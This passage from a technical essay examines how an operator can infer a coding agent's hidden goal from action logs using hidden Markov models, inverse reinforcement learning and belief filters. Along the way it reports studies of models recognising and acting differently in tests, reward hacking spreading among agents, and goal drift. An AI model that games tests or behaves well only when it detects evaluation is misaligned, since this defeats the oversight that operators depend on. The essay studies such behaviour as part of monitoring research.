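where the sum runs over the possible actions a. If the agent really has goal B, one action raises the logarithm of the odds on B by this amount on average. The worked example gives

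0.20·ln 0.5 + 0.20·ln 0.67 + 0.30·ln 1.2 + 0.30·ln 6 ≈ 0.37 nats.

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. An operator who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on goal B needs ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats to reach even odds, which takes about 19 actions on average if the goal doesn't change. But the evidence after 19 actions has a standard deviation of 4.3 nats, so the odds could easily be 70 times higher or lower than expected.

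Most of the evidence for B comes from test edits, which contribute 0.54 nats to the sum. Test runs add another 0.05, while file reads and source edits together subtract 0.22.

Now suppose that goal B raises the share of test edits from 5 percent to only a little over 8 percent. The divergence drops to about 0.01 nats, and reaching even odds takes about 690 actions. Changing goals make this worse. In the worked example, goal B lasts ten actions on average. Ten actions at 0.37 nats multiply the odds by about 40, but ten at 0.01 nats multiply them by 1.1. The filter would hardly react before the agent had gone back to fixing the bug. (How long a real monitor takes to raise an alarm also depends on where the operator sets the threshold.)

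### Hidden states without names

An operator who has no action probabilities could estimate them by fitting an HMM to unlabelled logs, as Li and Wang did. Could two different sets of parameters produce exactly the same logs? Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, prove that the probabilities of all runs of three consecutive actions determine the parameters, up to the naming of the states, if

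- the modeller knows the number of hidden states;
- the hidden chain is stationary, meaning that each state is equally common at every step;
- the transition matrix has full rank, which for two goals just means that the next goal depends on the present one;
- the action probabilities are linearly independent, so that no state's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'.

The proof relies on the persistence of the hidden state. Given the state at the middle step, the first and third actions are independent, so the three actions provide separate evidence about that state. In the worked example, test edits make up 9 percent of all actions in the long run, but 17.5 percent of the actions that follow a test edit. If the agent drew its goal afresh at every step, this association would vanish. We could then learn only the overall shares of the four actions from the log, and many pairs of goals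 could produce the same shares.

The worked example meets these conditions once goal B reaches its long-run share of one in six, although not at the start, when its probability is 0.05. But a log with four action labels can have at most four linearly independent states, so a coarse log limits how many goals this theorem covers. Li and Wang's model was at the limit, with five states and five kinds of tool call. A theorem in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) doesn't require linear independence but needs longer runs. For K states, the required length is (2K + 1)(K² − 2K + 2) + 1, which is 11 actions for two states and 188 for five.

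Exact failures of these conditions are rare. *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026), which relies on the theorem by Gassiat and colleagues, finds that its model is identifiable except on a measure-zero set of parameter values. Near failures matter more in practice, because the theorem assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. Two goals that differ by 0.01 nats are identifiable in principle, but a few hundred actions may not be enough to separate them.

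Identifiable parameters also don't show what each hidden state means. *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (2015) notes that permuting the hidden states gives the same HMM. The operator might learn from the fit that the agent edits tests 30 percent of the time in one state, but not whether it is cheating or repairing a bad test suite when it does so.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

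Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the reward an agent is maximising from its behaviour, faces a similar ambiguity. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many different rewards usually make the observed behaviour optimal. A reward that is zero everywhere, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. They suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour better than its alternatives by the largest margin. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also penalised rewards that are non-zero in many states. These rules select one reward but provide no evidence that the agent is maximising it.

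*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which rewards produce the same behaviour. For a noisily rational agent, two kinds of change to the reward leave the probability of every action the same.

Potential shaping adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount rate and Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of the task. For example, the coding agent might get a bonus for locating the fault and lose it at the next step. Along any route to the end, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(start), so they change the value of every route equally. This ambiguity is harmless to a monitor because potential shaping leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment.

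The other change, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a quick repair works four times in five in the sandbox. One agent values a working repair at 1 and a failed one at 0, for an average of 0.8. Another values a working repair at 0.5 and a failed one at 2, which also averages 0.8. If both value a careful repair at 0.6, both choose the quick one. The operator then deploys them on harder code, where quick repairs work only one time in five. The averages are now 0.2 and 1.7, so the first agent switches to careful repairs and the second does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's outcome probabilities change in the new environment, the old behaviour puts essentially no constraint on its expected reward there. The result requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, as they do here.

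The goals of a perfectly rational agent are even harder to infer, because its actions show only which option it thinks is best. A noisily rational agent sometimes makes mistakes, and their frequency shows how much worse it considers the alternatives. All these results assume unlimited data and a correct model of the agent's rationality.

The filter only has to choose between listed goals, so it does not need the exact reward. But two listed goals can call for the same actions in every situation the observer has seen. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this goal-environment ambiguity. In their example, a developer uses a human engineer's judgments to train an agent to label code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, the agent may have learned either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say.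 These goals lead to different labels only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that accepts any capable agent may then produce one with the wrong goal, though the proof does not establish how likely this is.

### Shared subgoals and mistaken beliefs

Different goals may require the same first steps. Reading the code and running the tests are useful whether the agent wants to fix the bug, game the tests or write a report on the repository. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues studied the same problem in a kitchen, where a robot had to work out which of 30 meals a person was making (*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, 2026). They generated 300,000 action sequences and trained a neural network on four fifths of them. The network identified the right meal for 84 percent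 of the rest, and they attribute the errors to steps that many recipes share.

In a layered model, an action within a subgoal that both goals are equally likely to select provides zero nats of evidence about which goal the agent has. If only one in ten of the coding agent's actions comes at a point where the goals differ, and each of those provides 0.37 nats, the average is 0.037 nats per action. Raising the odds from 1 to 1,000 to even would then take about 185 actions instead of 19.

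A mistaken belief can also look like a different goal, as when an agent with goal A edits a test that it wrongly thinks is faulty. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of a bad action: a wrong belief, an odd preference, and a failure to act on sound beliefs and preferences.

To separate them, Okcu and colleagues define a belief-action gap, which is the expected value of the best action under the agent's own beliefs minus that of the action it takes. Suppose the coding agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the test is wrong and a 30 percent chance that the source is. Changing the faulty file is worth 10 points to the agent, and changing the other file is worth nothing. Editing the test then has an expected value of 7, and editing the source has an expected value of 3. If the agent edits the source anyway, the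 gap is 4. Knowing for certain which file was faulty would raise the best expected value from 7 to 10, and Okcu and colleagues measure this gain of 3 separately as the value of perfect information.

They computed both quantities for 3,194 moves by GPT-OSS-20B in a maze with a key and a locked door, much like the one that Arghal and colleagues used. They estimated the agent's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices. The average gap was 0.467 for moves made without reasoning and 0.268 for moves made after reasoning, while the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, although those beliefs were less precise.

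Part of the gap may come from errors in the estimated preferences, which predicted only 45 percent of held-out moves after reasoning, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four moves. But in three illustrative cases, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Explaining such a move doesn't require a change in the agent's goal or beliefs.

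### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far past behaviour determines what an agent will do in a new environment. Their assumptions are generous to the observer:

- the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world;
- in the observed environment, the agent is right about the effects of each of its decisions;
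- it maximises expected utility under its model;
- the observer can measure that utility, and sees every decision often enough to estimate its effects.

Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the observed population, 40 percent of patients have the first of two blood pressure levels and 60 percent have the second. Patients do well 40 percent of the time under treatment 0 and 60 percent of the time under treatment 1. The operator now wants to use the AI on patients who take another drug that puts everyone at the first level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit every observation equally well but differ for these new patients. In one model, treatment 1 would succeed 80 percent of the time and treatment 0 would succeed 20 percent of the time. In the other, treatment 1 would succeed 40 percent of the time and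 treatment 0 would succeed 80 percent of the time. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

Past behaviour still narrows the range. The AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 over treatment 0 could in principle lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The observations restrict it to between −0.4 and 0.8. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 60 percent of patients whose blood pressure the drug would change, since nothing in the data shows what the AI expects for them. The range widens when the assumptions are weaker:

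| What the observer can assume | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is exactly right about the observed effects | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| It is right to within 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that agrees with at least 90 percent of the measured successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues something with no known relation to the measured utility | −1 | −1 |

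The observer could rule out a treatment only if one of these columns had a positive number. The general theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision after this kind of intervention. Another theorem shows that if the AI knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision from its past behaviour.

These theorems are about new environments. An agent that meets their assumptions is predictable in the environment where it was observed, so they do not show that filtering is hopeless. But they assume the observer already knows what the agent is maximising, which is what a goal filter has to infer. Friedl and colleagues add that the relaxed version covers only proxies that still correlate with the measured utility after the change. It does not cover a goal that matches the intended one in the sandbox but departs from it elsewhere.

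### Agents that recognise a test

An operator usually gets labelled logs from tests, and the agent may be able to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this ability in 12 language models. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored higher than that developer's older models.

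This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked directly. The same model may not think about it while working, or may not act on it. The result also depends on the choice of transcripts. Differences in which model wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11 percent of the variation in scores and could change the ranking of the models.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's awareness of being tested. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied across models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models which say they are being tested behave much as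 they otherwise would. It also cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A model's silence reveals little about whether it noticed a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models in its tests very rarely mentioned being evaluated, but says they probably sometimes noticed without saying so.

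Evaluators already treat this as a practical problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model often mentioned being tested, which would have made the results unreliable.

### The indistinguishability argument

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this problem into a theorem about "normative indistinguishability", which arises when agents with different values give an evaluator exactly the same evidence. The argument has three premises:

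1. The evaluator observes behaviour in a limited set of situations.
2. The agent's behaviour may depend on cues that correlate with being tested.
3. Two possible sets of values lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation and to different behaviour elsewhere.

It follows that no test of this kind can tell the two apart, however often the evaluator repeats it.

The conclusion is correct, but it follows almost immediately from assuming that such a pair exists. It would hold even for an agent unaware that it was being tested, since any finite set of observations fits several hypotheses about behavior that wasn't observed. Awareness matters because it undermines the usual remedy, which is to add more varied tests until few differences are left to find. If the agent behaves differently only when it sees no sign of a test, more tests with the same signs will not reveal the difference.

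The theorem also shows only that an alternative is possible. Suppose an operator initially assigns a 90 percent probability to an agent having goal A everywhere, 9 percent to it having goal B everywhere, and 1 percent to it having goal B only outside tests. A long series of tests with no sign of goal B practically rules out the second possibility. The other two fit the results equally well, so their odds stay at 90 to 1, and their probabilities become 98.9 and 1.1 percent. The tests have removed most of the risk, but they can't reduce the last 1 percent, which comes from the operator's prior opinion. Santos-Grueiro gives no way to estimate it, but writes that behavioural tests are informative and that the result is not a universal impossibility theorem.

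Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, to comply when its input clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a model when someone sets out to make one, but not how often it happens by accident.

An accident doesn't require bad values, either. In an example from the same paper, an agent is tested on bridges over lava that all have guardrails. One agent might rely on the guardrails and fall in without them. Another might deliberately take a risky shortcut when it sees no guardrails. Their test logs would be identical, although only the second agent has an unintended goal.

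How far can behaviour differ between tests and real use? Santos-Grueiro gives an upper limit. If the agent can respond to the difference only through the cues it sees, then

V ≤ √(2·I),

where V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any set of actions, and I is the information, in nats, that the cues carry about whether this is a test. Suppose tests and real use are equally common. If the cues allow the agent to guess correctly 80 percent of the time, I is 0.19 and V is at most 0.62. If they allow only 55 percent, I is 0.005 and V is at most 0.10. Making tests more realistic therefore limits the possible difference, whatever the agent's values are. The limit applies to a given set of cues, and a long run may supply more of them.

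Part of the argument doesn't apply to a filter that follows a deployed agent, because its log comes from real use. If the agent pursues goal B in deployment, the log contains those actions. But they are hard to interpret if the operator estimated the action probabilities from tests in which the agent behaved differently. And if a goal would affect the agent's actions only in some future situation, the operator can't detect it from the log so far, even with a catch-all goal in the model.

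### Situations that separate the goals

An observer who can influence the agent's situation can create states in which the agent's next action is likely to reveal its goal. Ghose and colleagues built their kitchen robot on this idea. For each state, they add up the differences between the action probabilities under every pair of goals. A state with a large sum is a critical decision point, where the robot can learn a lot about the person's goal from their next action.

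The robot and the person take turns. Before each move, the robot looks four moves ahead, considering the five most likely actions at each one. It prefers steps that suit many recipes, such as fetching a spoon, and steps that lead to a critical decision point. This leaves the person to make the choices that distinguish one meal from another. If the ingredients could make either a salad or a stew, the robot finishes gathering them and waits to see whether the person puts the kale in the bowl or the pan.

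In simulations, the recipes took 18.7 steps on average. This method added 0.70 unnecessary steps, compared with 11.0 for a method that updated its beliefs without seeking situations that would reveal the person's goal. A method that sought information more aggressively added 7.02, because it often took steps that didn't help with the actual meal. The simulated people followed fixed recipes from a list that the robot knew. The tests with a real robot were two case studies in which one of the researchers played the cook.

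The same idea can greatly increase the evidence per action for the coding agent. In the earlier case, a test has just failed, and editing it is the shortest route to goal B but a detour under goal A. With β = 1, a noisily rational agent edits the test with probability 0.84 under B and 0.04 under A. The divergence for that choice is 2.4 nats, so three such choices provide more evidence than the 19 ordinary actions. An operator could build sandbox tasks around choices like this, including some in which the test is wrong, to distinguish bad goals from honest corrections.

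More varied situations help with the other ambiguities too. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining data sources that rule out different rewards leaves fewer possible rewards, and suggest using behaviour from several environments. In the medical example, watching the AI treat some patients who already take the second drug would settle the question. Bellot and colleagues prove more generally that observing an agent in several environments tightens the bounds on predictions of what it will do next, provided the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in each one.

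The drawback of designing a situation to separate goals is that the agent may recognise it as artificial. Ghose and colleagues' cooks had no reason to hide what they were making, but an agent that recognises an artificial choice may behave differently there, so the test may not show how it acts in ordinary work. An operator could reduce this risk by searching real logs for moments where the goals happened to call for different actions, and giving those moments the most attention.

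### Evidence from inside the model

Two agents with the same behaviour may still differ internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that every model it examined distinguished tests from real use somewhere in its internal layers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment on a model trained to behave differently in tests. Adjusting the model's internal activity made it behave during a test as it did with real users. An operator who can adjust an agent's internal activity could obtain test logs that better represent its behaviour in real use, and use them to estimate the action model.

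But information inside a model does not necessarily guide its actions. Okcu and colleagues could read the agent's situation from its internal activity, but editing that activity gave them only limited control over its moves. Inserting part of its written reasoning from another decision had a much stronger effect. The agent's preferred move usually settled about halfway through its reasoning. When the agent stated a choice, its preference had nearly always settled first, typically about 500 tokens earlier (a token is a word or part of a word). A monitor that reads the reasoning as well as the actions might therefore get useful evidence before the agent acts, though the agent can state its decision well after making it.

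Within a DBN, an internal measurement is another observed variable with an arrow from the goal. Suppose a probe, a small program trained to read the model's internal activity, signals goal B at 60 percent of steps when the agent has that goal and at 20 percent when it has goal A. When the goal is B, each reading adds an average of 0.38 nats of evidence for B, about as much as an action in the worked example. The evidence from the probe and the actions can be added only if the probe's errors are independent of the actions given the goal. If the probe is actually detecting test edits, adding the two counts the same evidence twice. The operator also needs examples of agents with known goals to measure the probe's error rates, and those examples may again come from tests.

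## The Markov assumption and agents that reread their history

When the coding agent edited the tests twice in a row, the filter's probability for goal B (get the tests to pass by any means) rose from 0.293 to 0.698. The calculation treated the second edit as fresh evidence, as if the agent had chosen it without regard to the first, but the agent may only have been finishing a change it had already begun. The fourth of the five conditions rules this out by requiring that, given the present hidden state, the earlier past add nothing to the prediction of the next state or action.

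### Two independence claims

The condition combines two claims. The first is about the hidden state:

P(Xₜ | X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁) = P(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁).

If it holds, an agent that has had goal A (fix the bug) for two steps is as likely to switch to goal B as one that has had it for two hundred, and its actions in the meantime make no difference. The second claim is about the action:

P(Aₜ | X₁, …, Xₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Sₜ) = P(Aₜ | Xₜ, Sₜ),

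where Sₜ is the visible situation. Two agents with the same goal and the same failing test must choose each action with the same probabilities, whatever they did earlier. Neither claim requires the log to look memoryless. In the worked example test edits come in clusters, because goal B persists, and yet both claims hold.

A language-model agent strains both of them. Before each call, the surrounding software sends the model its instructions, its earlier calls and their results, and often its own notes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write this as a policy

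aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q),

where oₜ is the present observation, mₜ is whatever the agent retrieves from memory, and Q is the task. Even the observation may contain part of the earlier interaction. Designs differ in what the agent stores and when it looks things up: some retrieve memories only at the start of a task, others at every step. An agent with the same goal and the same failing test may therefore act differently because it has retrieved a different note. And an agent that rereads five failed repairs may be more likely to give up on the bug than one that rereads a single failure, which would violate the first claim.

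### One decision counted twice

Suppose that changing a test file usually takes several calls, so that after one test edit the agent makes another with probability 0.30 under either goal. The second edit then provides no evidence about the goal. The belief in B only follows the transition model, from 0.293 to 0.90 × 0.293 + 0.02 × 0.707 = 0.278. The simple filter, which multiplies the odds by six at every edit, gives 0.698 instead. The gap widens as the burst goes on:

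| Test edits in a row | Belief in B, simple filter | Belief in B, later edits treated as continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 0.698 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.912 | 0.265 |
| 4 | 0.965 | 0.253 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.242 |

The right answer probably lies between the two columns, because an agent with goal B may have more tests to tamper with and so continue longer. The layered models described earlier avoid the same error by attributing the whole burst to one subgoal. Here, a single arrow from the previous action to the next one is enough to avoid it.

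Double counting also exaggerates reassuring evidence, so the simple filter is overconfident in both directions. An agent that reads ten files in a row may have made one decision to look around, but the filter halves the odds on B ten times, apart from the effect of the transition model.

### A chain over whole contexts

In one sense, every language model satisfies the Markov assumption exactly. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the model's entire context, meaning all the text it reads before it produces the next token. A model with a vocabulary of T tokens and room for K of them has T + T² + … + Tᴷ possible contexts, on the order of Tᴷ. The model appends one token at a time and, once the context is full, drops the oldest. The next context depends only on the present one, so the contexts form a Markov chain.

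Zekri and colleagues could compute the whole transition table for a toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three, because it has only 14 possible contexts. The table for GPT-3 would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries, while the model was trained on about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

A monitor can't use this chain directly. A context of several thousand tokens practically never recurs, so the operator can't count how often one context follows another. The only practical way to get the transition probabilities is to run the language model on its full context, and the action log leaves out much of that text. The chain also has no variable for the goal, so the operator could predict the next token perfectly and still not know whether the agent has goal A or goal B. Finally, the proof concerns a model that extends its own text. Tool results and notes reloaded from files also enter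 an agent's context, so the state would have to include those files and whatever else determines the results.

Still, the theorem shows that an agent's memory does not in itself rule out a Markov model, because the state can include as much of the past as the modeller likes. The open question is how much an observer loses by using a state small enough to estimate, such as one containing a goal, a phase of work and a few facts from the log.

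### Agents that take over a drifted history

Experiments on goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given, provide some evidence. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage the portfolio of a fictional financial firm. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step was one trading quarter. Some stocks served this goal and others a rival goal, such as profit. News articles and emails from stakeholders pushed the agent towards the rival goal without telling it to switch.

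The drift score compares runs with and without this pressure. If the agent invests 80 percent of its budget in line with its goal without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, with 20 random seeds. When the goal was profit and the instructions stated it without emphasis, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was low emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. More emphatic instructions reduced drift significantly. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

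Another version of the experiment bears more directly on the Markov assumption. The agent first had to pursue the rival goal for a while, as a means to an end, and then return to its main goal. All four models drifted more when this phase lasted longer. Under the first independence claim, the length of the phase should not affect the chance of switching back. The researchers also found that drift went together with a growing tendency to match patterns in the context as it became longer.

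Newer models resist the pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of market for 30 quarters with profit as the goal. Only GPT-4o-mini drifted, apart from minor fluctuations in the other models. They then gave each newer model the full history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 quarters and had it continue the run for ten more.

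Several models that had shown no drift on their own now adopted it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal after taking over. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Most models varied a lot from run to run, and each experiment used ten seeds, so the ranking is uncertain.

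The researchers also tested whether a model's own history keeps it from adopting a new goal. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote its original instructions to require low emissions and let it continue for ten more quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched.

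These handovers come close to an experimental test of the graph. In the simple model of the coding agent, arrows run from the goal to the action and from one goal to the next, but none runs from an action to a later goal. If we read the arrows causally, as Pearl does, replacing an agent's past actions with another agent's should not affect its next choice, except through the visible situation. In the market the situation changed too, because the new model inherited GPT-4o-mini's stocks along with its history. This accounts for some of the drift. When GPT-4o-mini's run had included a long phase with a temporary goal, most of the newer models invested each new budget correctly but failed to sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count that as drift, because the agents had explicit instructions to use the total budget.

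If an operator replaces the model behind an agent halfway through a run, a filter that keeps its old belief may forecast better than one reset to its starting value, even though the new model has done nothing wrong. In the handover, this would have been the case for Qwen3-235B.

In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tests the effect of an agent's history apart from its material consequences. He wrote 100 scenarios in which the record already contained three harmful actions, and asked 17 models to choose the next one. Under neutral instructions, several leading models never chose a harmful option, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76 percent of scenarios. In a second condition, the instructions also asked for consistency with the record. GPT-5.5 then chose a harmful option in at most 3 percent of scenarios when only the latest of the three past actions was harmful, but in 76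 percent when the latest two were. A Markov model that conditions only on the previous action could not explain this difference, because that action was harmful in both cases. These were single choices after an invented history, with the models' reasoning switched off where possible, and may not reflect how the models behave in long runs.

In ordinary conversations, too, a model's behaviour depends somewhat on turns before the last one. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked models 20 related questions in a row and recorded whether each answer contained a refusal, a false statement or flattery of the user's opinion. They added the probability that a behaviour continues to the probability that its absence continues. The sum is 1 if the previous turn has no influence. For the agent's goals in the worked example, it would be 0.98 + 0.90 = 1.88. For three open models,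 it averaged almost 1.6 for refusals and about 1.1 for false statements. The previous turn had the most influence, but the turns two and three back still had some. Most of the carryover disappeared when the researchers shuffled the questions so that successive topics were unrelated. An agent working on one long task is more like a model answering the related questions than one answering the shuffled ones.

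Drift can also be compatible with a short memory. *Drift No More?* (2025) found in its experiments that drift levelled off rather than accumulating without limit, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level. The worked example's transition model also levels off without any long memory, since the probability of goal B settles at one in six when there is no evidence.

### Arrows between agents

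If several agents share a workspace, the history that an agent rereads includes the work of others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave more than 20,000 agents programming problems in which one of the tests rejected correct code. An agent could pass that test only by writing code to fool it, which the instructions forbade. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among agents who saw the record, 94 percent cheated if it showed that a cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 percent if it contained only honest work.

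These figures come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Accepted cheats also increased cheating in every other OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours and no submission carried a label. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The model weights were fixed throughout, so the change came from what the agents read.

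In a DBN, the operator can represent this influence by drawing an arrow from each neighbour's logged action to the agent's next goal. As long as the arrows between agents start from logged actions and not from hidden goals, the joint probability of the goals given the log splits into a separate factor for each agent. The operator can then run one small filter per agent and still get exact probabilities, without tracking the joint states, which number about 10⁷⁷ for 256 agents with two possible goals each.

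Suppose that seeing an accepted cheat raises the coding agent's chance of switching from goal A to goal B at the next step from 0.02 to 0.50. If the operator's probability for B was 0.051, it rises to 0.90 × 0.051 + 0.50 × 0.949 = 0.52 before the agent acts. Observing one test edit then raises it to 0.87, whereas a filter that ignores the teammate would give 0.293.

It is less clear that such an arrow should end at the goal. Vaid considers whether the accepted cheat acts as permission or simply shows the agent a method that works. In the second case, the arrow should run from the teammate's action to the agent's next action, and copying would reveal little about the agent's goal. Some results support the permission explanation. Among agents working alone with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 agents with an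 empty record and no such statement. When the record noted that a later audit had overturned the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. But 68 percent is still high, and an unlabelled snippet of a working cheat raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, so seeing the method probably matters too.

The evidence on how long the influence lasts is also mixed. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 percent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39 percent cheated. On the second problem in the networks, where no one had labelled a cheat as accepted, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The influence seems to remain mostly in the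 text of the conversation, so an operator might model it as part of the agent's context that disappears when the context does, rather than as a lasting change in the agent.

The same thing can happen without a planted cheat. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study from September 2026, in which 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. After one agent found a hole in the proof checker, fake proofs spread through a shared library to the remaining problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints. If an operator ran 100 filters with no arrows between them, each would have to detect the cheating independently.

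### Testing for a longer memory

An operator can check logs for memory beyond one step. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that groups the steps of agents' runs into states, fits a Markov chain that ends in success or failure, and then applies two tests. One compares the number of steps that successful runs take with the number that the chain predicts. The other compares a first-order chain, in which the next state depends on the present one, with a second-order chain that also uses the state before. It computes

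Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the two chains and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. The second term is a penalty for complexity, and the test rejects the first-order chain if Δ is negative. With four action labels, a first-order chain has 4 × 3 = 12 free probabilities and a second-order chain has 16 × 3 = 48. The extra memory must therefore improve the log-likelihood by more than 36 nats, or 0.018 nats per action in a log of 2,000 actions.

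On 30 sets of runs from a first-order chain, both tests accepted the first-order model every time. On 15 sets from a second-order chain, the order test rejected that model every time, but the test of completion times never did. A model can therefore predict quite well how long an agent will take and still be wrong about the influence of earlier steps. A program generated all these runs, and the paper leaves tests on real agents for later.

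When the state is hidden, a log can fail this kind of test even if both independence claims hold. In the worked example, once goal B has reached its long-run share, the probability of a test edit is 0.14 after a file read followed by a test edit, and 0.24 after two test edits. The last action is the same in both cases, but two edits are stronger evidence that the agent has goal B, and the goal tends to persist. To test the filter, the operator should instead check whether knowing the previous action improves the filter's forecasts on new logs. If it doesn't, the hidden state and the visible situation already account for whatever matters in that action.

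Results from real agents suggest that an agent's next action depends on more than its previous one. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) estimates how uncertain an agent's next step is, given its last few steps. The table shows this uncertainty in bits.

| Runs | No earlier steps | Last step | Last two | Last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (software repair) | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
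| SWE-smith (synthetic software tasks) | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web (web navigation) | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Knowing the last step removes between half and two thirds of the uncertainty. In the SWE-agent runs, the step before it removes a quarter of what is left, and the one before that removes almost none. The Mind2Web figure rises from 0.74 to 0.79, which shows that these estimates contain some error, since knowing more can't increase the true uncertainty.

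Cho and colleagues also compared forecasts on new runs. For SWE-agent, a model that used only the last step had an average loss of 1.07 bits per step, and a regression that used the last seven had a loss of 0.69. The difference is about 0.27 nats, while in the worked example each action of an agent with goal B provides an average of 0.37 nats of evidence for B. The 0.37 figure is invented, so the comparison is rough, but the effect of habits that a one-step model misses could plausibly be about as large as the differences between goals it's supposed to detect. When the researchers predicted which runs would fail, though, measures based on two earlier steps did slightly worse than measures based on one.

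*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) also found that a coding agent's own history was the dominant predictor of its next action, and that dependencies between parts of the code mattered much less. Predictability depended heavily on the agent's last action. The right action was among the model's top three predictions 47 percent of the time after a search and 16 percent of the time after a file read.

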